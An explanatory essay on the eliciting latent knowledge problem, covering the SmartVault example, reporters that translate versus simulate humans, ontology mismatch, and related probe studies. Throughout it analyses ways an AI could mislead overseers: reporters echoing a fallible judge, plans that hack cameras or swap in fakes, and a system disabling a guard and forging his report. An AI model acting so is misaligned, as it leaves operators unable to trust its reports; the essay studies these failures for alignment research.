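# Eliciting latent knowledge when an AI's concepts differ from ours: which cases stay clear

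## The diamond in the vault and the problem of asking an AI what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for ways to keep AI systems doing what their operators intend, named the problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, along with a long series of attempted solutions, and for each one they could imagine a case where it failed. The problem is still open, and in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. ARC has moved on to a broader programme, which Christiano (2026) describes in *returning to arc* as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do.

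"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks. The AI may observe the hidden fact directly, or it may only be better than the person at inferring it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that streams camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator and the AI receive the same data, but the operator can't interpret the cloud of laser points, while the AI may get good estimates of shapes and distances from it.

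### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so its owner trains an AI to do it. The core of this AI is the predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault. People watch the forecast videos and rate them. Another model learns to reproduce their ratings, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video gets a high predicted rating.

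The design is attractive because the raters don't have to understand the actions, but this is also its weakness. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or feed the camera a picture of a diamond, and the forecast footage looks just as good. The planner ranks plans by their footage, so it can't distinguish these plans from ones that protect the diamond. The search can therefore settle on a plan that loses the diamond even when the predictor forecasts accurately, the raters rate honestly, and no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone.

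More cameras or a guard who checks in person would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but did not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat all the sensors together, or incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. Their alternative is to draw on what the predictor already knows. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has hacked it, the predictor must account for the hack somewhere in its computation, so in an everyday sense it knows that something is wrong. If the owner could ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a bare "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if nobody could follow how the theft worked.

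### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter, a component added to read the predictor's internal state and answer human questions, would give this answer. Training it requires questions that people can answer themselves, so the obvious approach is to start with easy situations. In these, a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is easy to see. The reporter scores well when its answers match people's answers. The hope is that it will keep answering correctly in situations that people cannot follow.

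To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor works as a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from "a thief enters" to "the diamond is on the pedestal" means that the chance of finding the diamond there depends on whether a thief came in. Once the values of a few variables are fixed, the net determines how probable each value of the others is, and working out these probabilities is called inference. The imagined predictor plugs in the footage so far and the planned actions, infers everything else, from the voltage on a wire to the location of the diamond, and reads the future footage off the result. The example also treats the human mind as a Bayes net, but a different one.

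Nobody thinks real networks are this orderly. The reason for the simplification is that an honest reporter should be possible for such an orderly predictor, so if a training method fails even there, we have little reason to expect it to work on a messier one.

Two reporters could work in very different ways. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks whether they lie on the pedestal. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, and gives that as its answer, without using what the predictor has worked out. The two reporters would answer the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal as follows.

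| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and props a crude photograph before the camera | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it after a hack that no viewer could detect | A diamond | No | Yes |

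The case that matters, the undetectable hack, is missing from the training data because people would label it wrongly. The reporters agree on everything else, so they earn the same score, and the score can't determine which one training produces. If the raters sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings and count an answer as honest when it gives the value that the agent itself finds most probable. They consider a training method that favours no agent over another if both perform optimally in training. If the judge who marks the answers never errs during training but would err in at least one situation outside it, such a method may produce an agent that predicts the judge's verdicts instead of answering honestly.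 If the judge does err during training, in a way that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up predicting the judge. The result for the judge who never errs in training shows that a dishonest agent can arise but doesn't estimate how often. It also doesn't rule out success for methods that favour some optimal agents over others, for instance by penalising some feature of the reporter's internal computation.

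### Proposing a method and then breaking it

ARC works on ELK by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works internally and how the humans in that world think, and then describes a bad reporter that the method might produce there. The builder may object that the story contradicts itself or known facts, but not merely that it is unlikely. If the story stands, the builder needs a new method. Christiano (2021) defends this standard in *My research methodology*, partly because it speeds up research, since thinking up one story of failure is often easier than working out how an algorithm would behave in practice. A method that survived would also have a good chance of working on future AI whose design nobody can yet foresee.

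To counter the human simulator, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose, and label what really happened. Suppose people could find a hundred software flaws in the camera if they looked. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an onlooker checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this onlooker is now penalised. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does perfectly in training but still fails when the vault's AI exploits some quirk of transistors that no human knows about.

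So the builder supplies AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that networks learn by gradient descent, a long run of small adjustments to their internal numbers that reduces their errors, and that this may pick up knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that has to end with a human understanding it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could well take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. With any reasonable amount of resources, the humans and their assistants might then never catch up with the predictor.

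To defeat a proposal, the breaker needs a single case in which the reporter gave an unmistakably wrong answer although the predictor knew better. People can recognise such a case without a theory that settles all the others, so none of these rounds required anyone to define knowledge. Christiano's post on method compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions of security. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, one author wrote that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" either, and that firming up the concepts would seem important if all the counterexamples turned out to be borderline cases.

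One clear failure is enough to reject a method, but passing every clear case anyone can think of does not prove that a method works, since a proof would need a definition of success. Christiano and colleagues accept this. They do not expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone solves it, and in the meantime they rely on human judgement to decide whether a method succeeds.

They also restrict ELK to questions that people already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what was going on, and they call this *narrow elicitation*. The reporter need not explain how the thief got in, which may be beyond human comprehension. In the same discussion, Cotra said that people only have to be able to understand the outcome, that the diamond is no longer in the room. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would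 be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who stay safe and have room to grow wiser can settle the harder questions later.

### A predictor without diamonds

The next round causes trouble for the game itself. If gradient descent learns faster than people do, the builder can try to give people what it has learned. The builder would search for the change to the human Bayes net that yields the best predictions, let people adopt it, and have them label the training data with their improved understanding. The breaker replies that the best net may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well but not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

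Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*. An ontology here is the set of concepts or variables that a person or a model uses to represent the world. When the predictor's ontology differs from the human one, a human concept may have no single counterpart inside the predictor. In the standard example, people think of a diamond as one solid object that persists over time, while a predictor might track only atoms. Some of those are carbon atoms locked in a crystal, but no variable represents the diamond, and the predictor can forecast the footage without ever computing where the diamond is.

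The illustration can't be taken literally because, as Christiano explains in his post on method, no computer can run a detailed atom-by-atom simulation of a world that includes that same computer. But he argues there that the same difficulty arises with a predictor whose concepts are merely finer than human ones, or simple but alien. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues thought a clean mismatch between levels of physics was unlikely. They worried more about messy mismatches, where a person looking at the predictor's computations might not recognise them as concepts at all.

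Friedl and colleagues assume in their theorem that the human and the AI share one set of variables, which excludes cases where their concepts differ. They list this assumption as a limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

That puzzle matters for ARC's method, which depends on cases where everyone agrees that the model knew better. Agreement comes easily when the predictor shares our concepts. It has a variable for the diamond's location, the value is "in the thief's bag", and the reporter answers "on the pedestal". If the predictor tracks atoms and has no such variable, the diamond is still in the thief's bag, and the predictor's forecasts may be just as good. But when somebody doubts that the predictor knows this, there is no longer one place inside it to point to. One person might hold that a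 good enough account of the atoms already contains the answer. Another might reply that if a fact takes a great deal of further calculation to extract, the predictor could work it out but doesn't yet know it. To separate serious doubts from quibbles, ARC's method needs a way to tell when a predictor with other concepts still clearly knows the answer.

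## What makes a case clear without a definition of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues give two informal tests for deciding whether a model knew better than it said. The shorter test has three conditions, and the breaker has to argue for all of them to win a round:

- The model understands the question.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong.
- It knows that the answer is wrong.

"The model" here means the predictor together with its reporter. Christiano and colleagues define none of the key words, but they describe what would satisfy each condition. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what they mean by "diamond" or "in the room". A wrong answer is usually unambiguously wrong if the question is about something concrete that people can easily grasp and the situation is a central example, not a border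 case. The model most likely knows its answer is wrong if it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming the event did not happen.

Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor infers that the fake will be there, so it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. The reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. The model can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms, the real diamond is several streets away, and the forecast depends on the swap, which the reporter doesn't mention.

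The example is easy partly because it stipulates why the predictor forecasts a diamond. With a real network, someone would have to find the reason, and if the predictor tracks only atoms, it is less obvious what to look for. The longer test, a list of seven criteria, shows exactly where such a predictor causes trouble.

### The seven criteria and the swapped diamond

Several of the criteria mention the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. For the predictor, the loss measures how much the predicted footage differs from what the camera records.

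| Criterion | In the swapped-diamond case | Does it depend on the predictor's concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the outside world, here and in the relevant training examples | It is about where a stone is | No |
| The wrong and the right answer are very different | "Yes" and "no" | No |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | A stone in a thief's bag no longer reflects light into the camera | No |
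| The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and answers correctly where people can check | It can predict what people say about diamonds and fakes, and it reports crude thefts | Hardly |
| The fact matters to the loss | Taking the diamond usually changes the footage | No |
| Some feature of the computation robustly correlates with the fact, and this correlation lowers the loss | Something inside the predictor changes when the diamond leaves, and the forecasts are better for it | Yes |
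| On this particular input, the output has a much lower loss than it would have if the other answer were right, because of that same feature | The forecast gets some detail right that would be different if the diamond had stayed | Partly |

Anyone can check the four criteria marked "no" without looking inside the predictor, because they concern people, the world and the training task. A stolen diamond stops reflecting light into the lens whether the predictor represents it as one stone or as a lattice of carbon atoms. With either representation, the predictor gets the footage wrong if it fails to predict an ordinary theft.

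The question also has to be unambiguous in training, because otherwise the wrong answer could come from a different reading of the question. If the raters had sometimes used "in the room" to mean "visible on camera", the reporter might have learned that meaning, and its answer about the fake would then be reasonable. The requirement that the answers be very different matters mainly for quantities. If someone asks how much the diamond weighs, an error smaller than the uncertainty about its weight doesn't show that the model left out information it had.

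A predictor can meet the criterion about language without sharing our concepts. What people say about diamonds is part of the world it predicts, so with a good enough model of people it can forecast their speech, whatever variables it uses. But the human simulator relies on the same ability, so meeting the criterion doesn't show that a predictor connects the word "diamond" to its own representation of where the diamond is, even if it uses the word perfectly.

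The criterion depends on the predictor's concepts mainly through the internal feature. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, that variable is the feature. If it tracks atoms, any candidate feature has to combine a huge number of variables, and the criterion doesn't specify how complicated the combination may be. If any function of the predictor's internal state counts as a feature, the criterion is too easy to meet. The state includes the early footage and the planned actions, so whenever these are enough to infer the theft, some function of the state correlates with it, even if the predictor never made the inference. If only single variables count, a predictor that tracks atoms fails the criterion, although its forecasts may depend on exactly where the diamond's carbon goes. A sensible standard lies between these extremes, and choosing it means deciding how much computation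 a translation may do before it is inferring the answer itself rather than extracting what the predictor had already inferred.

The correlation must also be what lowers the loss, and finding a correlation doesn't establish this. Researchers often look for correlations in a network with a probe, a small model trained to read a fact from the network's activations (the internal numbers it computes for a given input). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

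*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) contains a starker case. Its experiments use a process with hidden states, where the best way to predict the next symbol is to keep updating the probability of each state. In the small language model OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read these probabilities from the activations very well. But the researchers could not steer the output by changing the activations, even when they replaced the whole vector. The same kind of intervention worked in another pre-trained model. So a fact may be readable inside a network without meeting the criterion.

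The last criterion concerns the particular input, and a convincing fake doesn't always meet it. If the fake were so good and the thief so quick that every pixel of the footage would have been the same had the diamond stayed, the forecast would be equally accurate whether or not the swap happened, and the criterion would fail. The predictor could have produced the right footage without determining whether the swap took place. The criterion is met only if the swap leaves some trace in the footage, perhaps a glint too faint for a person to notice, and the predictor gets that trace right. It can do this in terms of stones or of atoms, so the comparison of losses doesn't depend on its concepts. The criterion depends on them only because it attributes the success to the same internal feature as before.

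### Strong evidence without a definition

Christiano and colleagues present the seven criteria as compelling evidence of knowledge when all of them are met. They don't claim that each criterion is necessary for knowledge, and they admit that they cannot test whether the criteria hold in an arbitrary situation. Even when all seven are met, a builder may still argue that, intuitively, the model did not know, and people then have to judge whether it did.

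In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski argues that a solution may eventually need a definition of knowledge, and he tries one from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick says someone knows a truth if they believe it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Demski tests this on a row of dominoes. A predictor sees the first domino fall and expects the last one to fall too, which looks like knowledge. But if somebody held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it has seen only the first. The predictor therefore fails Nozick's test if "would" refers to this kind of intervention. To avoid this, Demski replaces the interventions with conditional probabilities, so that knowing means the belief is highly correlated with the fact.

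The criterion about the particular input handles the dominoes without this repair, because it keeps the forecast fixed and changes only the world. A forecast that a domino will fall is accurate in the real world and inaccurate in a world where somebody holds the domino up, so the predictor meets the criterion. But Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", and in harder cases the result may depend on which counterfactual is chosen.

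This looseness has done little harm to ARC's purpose so far. The human simulator answers wrongly even when the question is simple and the predictor understands the situation well, so the breaker can always pick an easy case.

### Unclear questions and unclear knowledge

Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with one who replaces the diamond's atoms, one by one, with new carbon atoms over many years. They call the quick swap a central example of undetectable robbery and the slow replacement a non-central example.

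In the slow case, someone could know the history of every atom and still not know how to answer "Is the diamond still in the room?" People formed their concept of a diamond around stones that keep their atoms, and that concept doesn't settle how many atoms can be replaced before the original diamond is gone. That makes this an *unclear question*, even though "Are more than half of the atoms new?" has a definite answer throughout the same event.

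The quick swap leaves no such doubt, because the diamond is gone. But suppose the predictor tracks atoms and has never computed anything that corresponds to the diamond's location. It still forecasts the footage correctly, including the faint glint of the fake. This is a case of *unclear knowledge*, because whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone depends on how much of the calculation from atoms to the diamond's location we count as already done.

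Each doubt can occur without the other. Giving the predictor a variable for every diamond would not make the slow swap any clearer. A predictor that tracks atoms could have a complete record of the slow swap, leaving no doubt about its information, and the question would still have no definite answer. Different concepts inside the predictor therefore make it unclear what the predictor knows, but they do not by themselves make the question unclear. They could do that indirectly, if a planner that relies on the predictor found actions that people would never have considered, such as the slow swap.

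The remedies also differ. People can settle an unclear question by deciding what they mean, but studying the predictor won't settle it. When it is unclear whether the predictor knows the answer, they need to look more closely at the predictor or find a better account of what counts as knowing, and redefining "diamond" doesn't help.

Narrow elicitation deliberately excludes unclear questions. Excluding cases where it's unclear whether the predictor knows the answer would be much worse, because the vault's owner wants to catch the quick swap, and the diamond is gone whether or not people agree that the predictor knew.

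### A representation need not be a belief

The criteria test whether something inside the model tracks the fact. Shiller (2022), in *Two Challenges for ELK*, objects that an AI may represent many things it does not believe. To forecast events in the vault, it might keep track of what the thief believes, what a guard believes and what a later observer would conclude. If the guard is usually right in training, a reporter could learn to read out the AI's record of the guard's beliefs. When the fake fools the guard, this reporter answers that the diamond is still there. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related point that people may learn about the world from information stored in a model even if the states that store it are not knowledge.

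Something similar has happened in experiments. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a model's knowledge without labelled answers. It turns each question into a version that ends in "yes" and a version that ends in "no", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe's loss for each question is

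(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second when at least one of them is close to zero. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, even an irrelevant one, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. This counts against the idea behind the loss, which was that few things inside a network besides knowledge would behave so consistently.

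Farquhar and colleagues then added an expert called Alice to prompts containing film reviews. Each prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion accurately but failed to identify whether the review itself was positive. When the researchers instead ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", the probes did no better than chance on the reviews, and many had learned to detect the extra word.

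These results show how a reporter can pick up the wrong representation, but clear cases are still possible. In the swapped-diamond case, a reporter that repeats the guard's belief clearly fails, because it gives the wrong answer to a definite question while the predictor's forecast depends on the truth. The breaker could use this case as another counterexample. Shiller's objection makes the right representation harder to find, but it gives no reason to doubt that the predictor has one in such a case.

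Researchers can also try to separate beliefs from other representations by how the model uses them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy* requires it to be mostly right on topics where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence* requires it to treat negations, combinations and rephrasings of a claim consistently.
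- *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading it to work across different subjects.
- *Use* requires the model to rely on it, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to output.

They illustrate the requirement of use with a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation.

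Showing that a representation affects the output would not be enough to answer Shiller, because the predictor also uses its record of the guard's beliefs to forecast what the guard will do. Researchers could distinguish this record from the predictor's own account of where the diamond is by changing each and comparing the effects on the forecast. If they changed the record to say that the guard believes the diamond is gone, the forecast should show the guard raising the alarm. If they changed the predictor's own account, the forecast about the diamond itself should change, for instance in what appears when the thief opens the bag. With a predictor that tracks atoms, however, the researchers would first have to know which combination of variables to change.

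Two of the requirements also fit poorly with a predictor whose concepts differ from ours. Herrmann and Levinstein want the representations they identify to be useful to the people interpreting the model, so they exclude any representation that plays the role of a belief inside the model but that we can't easily interpret or measure. They defend uniformity on similar practical grounds. This is reasonable for building a measuring instrument, but in ELK it could exclude the knowledge that the vault's owner needs. If a predictor failed these requirements, that would show that people can't yet read it, but it might still have that knowledge.

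Some evidence suggests that the beliefs of a character played by one of today's models can be told apart from the model's own. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. They used probes to score statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character, it adopted the identity almost perfectly, but the claims the character would have believed moved up the scale by only 0.05. Training that instead made the model broadly malicious moved false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track something close to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is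 to appear in text.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids much of the philosophical difficulty by choosing its cases carefully. The researchers asked a model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant and dropped the question if the answers disagreed with the known truth. They then had the model play a character who contradicts those facts and tested whether probes could still recover its earlier answers. This puts ARC's approach into practice, because a lie detector counts as failing only on facts that the model demonstrably has. But the method works only if the model states the fact openly at some point and people know that it is true. Neither condition holds for the undetectable theft, where the evidence that the model knows has to come from successful prediction.

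Shiller's worry is stronger when there is no single representation to find. The AI might consist of sub-agents with different opinions, and what it believes as a whole might depend on how it combines them. Shiller compares this to finding out what the US Senate believes by asking one senator who usually sides with the majority. Or the AI may never represent the fact explicitly, so the reporter has to infer it. Some such inferences are legitimate, like a reader's inference about what happens between two scenes of a novel, but others are like a book report by a student who skipped several chapters. A predictor that tracks atoms raises the same problem, because its reporter must infer the diamond from the atoms. Here the objection does affect whether a case is clear, since people may disagree on whether the reporter found a belief or made one up.

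### Failing a clear case with shared concepts

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that a reporter can fail even without these difficulties with foreign concepts. The theorem assumes that there is a shared set of variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Under these assumptions, neither the questions nor the agent's knowledge is unclear.

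Even so, training may produce an agent that simulates a judge who is always right in training but makes mistakes elsewhere. The theorem applies only if the training method is *indifferent* between agents that behave optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The proof compares an agent whose goal is to give the most probable answer based on its information with one whose goal is to give the answer the judge would give. As long as the judge makes no mistakes, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, so the method may produce it. When the judge is wrong, this agent gives the judge's answer.

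Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. This follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. The main point is that feedback on behaviour alone, however accurate, gives no grounds for dropping that assumption.

Another of their theorems connects this to clear cases. Suppose the agent's observations are enough to determine the true answer, the best decision depends on what the world is like, and the agent's answer doesn't alter the facts that determine its reward. Then, in almost all such environments, an agent above some threshold of capability will always have the truth as its best guess. If the judge is wrong in such a case, an agent that simulates the judge gives a false answer to a definite question while its own model of the world favours the true one. It fails a clear case even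 though it shares every concept with the people who trained it.

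## Translating the predictor's concepts into human concepts

If the predictor and its owner use the same variables, an honest reporter only has to read out the right one. Otherwise, it also needs a translation, a rule that converts a state described in the predictor's concepts into one described in human concepts. In 2021, before the full report on ELK, Christiano wrote a small formal model of this that shows exactly where the direct translator and the human simulator differ.

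### Two world-models and two routes between them

The human picture of the world has four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories of the world in human terms. In one history the diamond sits on its pedestal all night, and in another a thief carries it off at two o'clock.
- P gives the probability of each history before anyone has looked. It combines what people expect to find at the start with how they think things behave.
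- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as every video the camera could record.
- O gives the observation that each history would produce.

The predictor has its own picture, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both pictures have to account for the same footage, so they share the observations Ω, but everything else may differ. For instance, the histories in S′ might describe atoms.

Human questions have meaning only in human terms. The function Answer(q, p) therefore takes a question q and a probability distribution p over human histories. Someone who reasons perfectly from the footage ω answers with

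HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The inner expression is the probability of each human history s, given that the camera recorded ω. To compute it, the person discards every history that would have produced different footage and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The answer Christiano wants is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Here the predictor does inference over its own histories s′. The *intended map* c, from S′ to S, then converts each history into a human one. The probability of a human history is the total probability of all the predictor's histories that c maps to it. The direct translator gives IntendedAnswer, and the human simulator gives HumanAnswer.

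The human simulator also translates, but by an *indirect map* that goes through the observations:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

This rule takes one of the predictor's histories, computes what the camera would record, and infers which human histories would have produced that recording. It returns a distribution instead of a single history because many histories can look alike on camera. It uses nothing about s′ except the recording, so two histories with the same recording always get the same translation.

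Let REAL′ be a history in which the diamond stays on the pedestal, and FAKE′ one in which a thief takes it and hacks the camera so that it still shows the diamond. REAL and FAKE are the same two situations in human terms. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The indirect map sends both to REAL, or gives REAL nearly all the probability, because people think a perfect hack is very unlikely. The mistake comes from inferring the situation from the footage, not from a missing concept, since FAKE is in S and people can easily imagine a hacked camera.

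The predictor can do better than people with the same footage because P′ and O′ are better than P and O. For example, if the hack makes a few pixels flicker, people may treat the flicker as noise, while in the predictor's model only a hacked camera flickers like that.

Something similar has happened in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people trained an AI to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching videos sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

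### The diamond at position (x, y, z)

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that stores what is at each position (x, y, z). The human has a single variable for where the diamond is, and the intended map checks which value of that variable the diamond's coordinates fall under.

Suppose the predictor has inferred the following from the footage and the planned actions (the numbers are invented). The footage looks the same in all four histories, except for flickers that people ignore.

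| Predictor's history | Position of the diamond | Probability | Human description under c |
|---|---|---|---|
| s′₁ | (2, 3, 1) | 0.03 | On the pedestal |
| s′₂ | (2, 4, 1) | 0.02 | On the pedestal |
| s′₃ | (9, 1, 1) | 0.60 | In the thief's bag |
| s′₄ | (40, 7, 0) | 0.35 | In the thief's bag |

The pedestal has a total probability of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, and the bag has 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95. The direct translator therefore answers that the diamond is probably gone. Even this simple map depends on more than the diamond's position, because (9, 1, 1) counts as "in the thief's bag" only if the positions around it contain a bag.

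Suppose that, before watching the footage, a person assigns a probability of 0.95 to the diamond staying put, 0.049 to a theft in plain view, and 0.001 to a theft with a perfect hack. The footage shows a diamond, which rules out the theft in plain view. The probability that the diamond is still there becomes 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001), or about 0.999. The indirect map gives this figure for every row of the table, so the human simulator assigns a higher probability to "yes" than the direct translator assigns to "no".

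### Why a translation should exist at all

It is clear what c should do in this example. In general, though, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify precisely what the translation should do, or even explain why we should expect it to exist. Their intuitive picture is that the predictor's model and the human model both predict well, presumably because each corresponds to reality in some way. A correct translation would combine the two correspondences, going from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the human model.

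Christiano's earlier model contains the same idea. He suggests treating S and S′ as two descriptions of an unobserved real world S*, so that a translation could go from S′ to S* to S instead of from S′ to Ω to S. But nobody has a description of S* that is independent of every model. The footage is the only thing the two models share that anyone can write down, and translating through it gives c*. So this idea explains what would make a translation correct, but not how to find one.

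Good predictions don't guarantee that a model's concepts can be translated faithfully into ours. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (2025) connects this problem, which the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, to the question of when faithful translation is possible.

Lang and Forré give a definition that fits the picture of going through reality. For each possible course of events ξ, let λ(ξ) list how strongly each human feature is present, and let λ̂(ξ) list the internal numbers of an AI model. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function Ψ for which

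Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

"Linear" means that each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Both lists depend on ξ, which represents the actual course of events. The human list is idealised because it records the features that are actually present, including ones people couldn't detect, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct. The definition is therefore exact but hard to apply, since testing Ψ on a difficult case requires already knowing the answer.

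Lang and Forré assume without proof that such a translation exists for very capable models, partly because other researchers have found many human concepts in linear form inside existing networks. A weak model could easily lack such a translation. For example, if it can't determine whether a proof is correct, no weighted sum of its internal numbers will show whether the proof is correct.

The definition implies that if two courses of events leave the model in the same internal state but differ in a human feature, no translation, linear or not, can be right about both. A perfect translation therefore requires the predictor to distinguish everything that the human concepts distinguish.

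ARC can put off the general question because its method needs only cases where the right translation is clear, such as a simulated world of cells simple enough for someone to write the translation down. In other cases, the prospects for translation depend on how the predictor's concepts differ from ours.

### Finer, coarser and unrecognisable concepts

A predictor with finer concepts than ours passes this test. If it tracks atoms, it represents the quick theft as many carbon atoms moving from the pedestal to the bag. No arrangement of atoms puts the diamond in both places, so the diamond question has a definite answer and a translation into our concepts exists.

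But that translation may be very long. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding layers between the human and the predictor, starting with rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. Each layer can make the rule for finding an everyday object more complicated. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may require consulting many of them.

Some of the missing layers may lie below the terms people use to define a diamond. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary agent built to make as much diamond as possible, whose designers gave it the atomic physics of 1900. The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so atoms are not basic in it. Finding diamonds in an accurate model would first require finding the atoms.

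The longer the translation, the less clear it is that the predictor already knows the diamond is gone. In the worst case, the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter could then easily make up the structure people hope to find. The diamond is still definitely gone in this case, but it is unclear whether the predictor knows it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats a clean difference in physics as one of the easier kinds of mismatch. Scientists are good at working out how new structures implement old ones, so people might be able to keep up with the predictor, and the correct translation might be relatively easy to pick out.

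A predictor with *coarser or higher-level concepts* than ours may never compute the fact in question. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts the distant future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It might still predict quite well what a particular person will say. A reporter asked what that person really believes could draw on those predictions, but the predictor would contain no representation of the belief to report.

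In the vault example, a coarse predictor might sort nights into types. One type could be "professional raid, normal footage afterwards", which covers both nights when the thieves found the diamond and nights when they didn't, so no translation can always give the right answer about where the diamond is. At most, we could extract a probability. The question still has a definite answer, but the predictor doesn't represent it, so a wrong answer from the reporter is not a clear failure of ELK.

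A predictor this coarse can't forecast every trace of the theft. Suppose a fake diamond glints slightly differently from the real one, and the predictor gets the glint right whether or not the diamond was swapped. Then its internal state must differ between the two cases, even if its variables are about types of raid. The predictor therefore distinguishes a swap from no swap, and the diamond question may be a clear case again.

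Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches with *unstructured concepts*, which are neither finer nor coarser than ours. They tentatively suggest that rules about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or that the predictor might reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures important regularities but isn't organised into levels. They point out that in 2021 researchers could recognise some of the computation in large language models but also found a great deal that they couldn't. Christiano and colleagues thought such models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

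The question stays clear here too, because the diamond is either on the pedestal or not. If the forecast depends on the theft, some function of the predictor's state also separates theft from no theft. But if that function is complicated, people may have no independent way to tell whether it extracts a conclusion the predictor has already reached or computes that conclusion itself. The mismatch then turns a clear failure into a dispute about what the predictor knows, which more information about the diamond can't settle.

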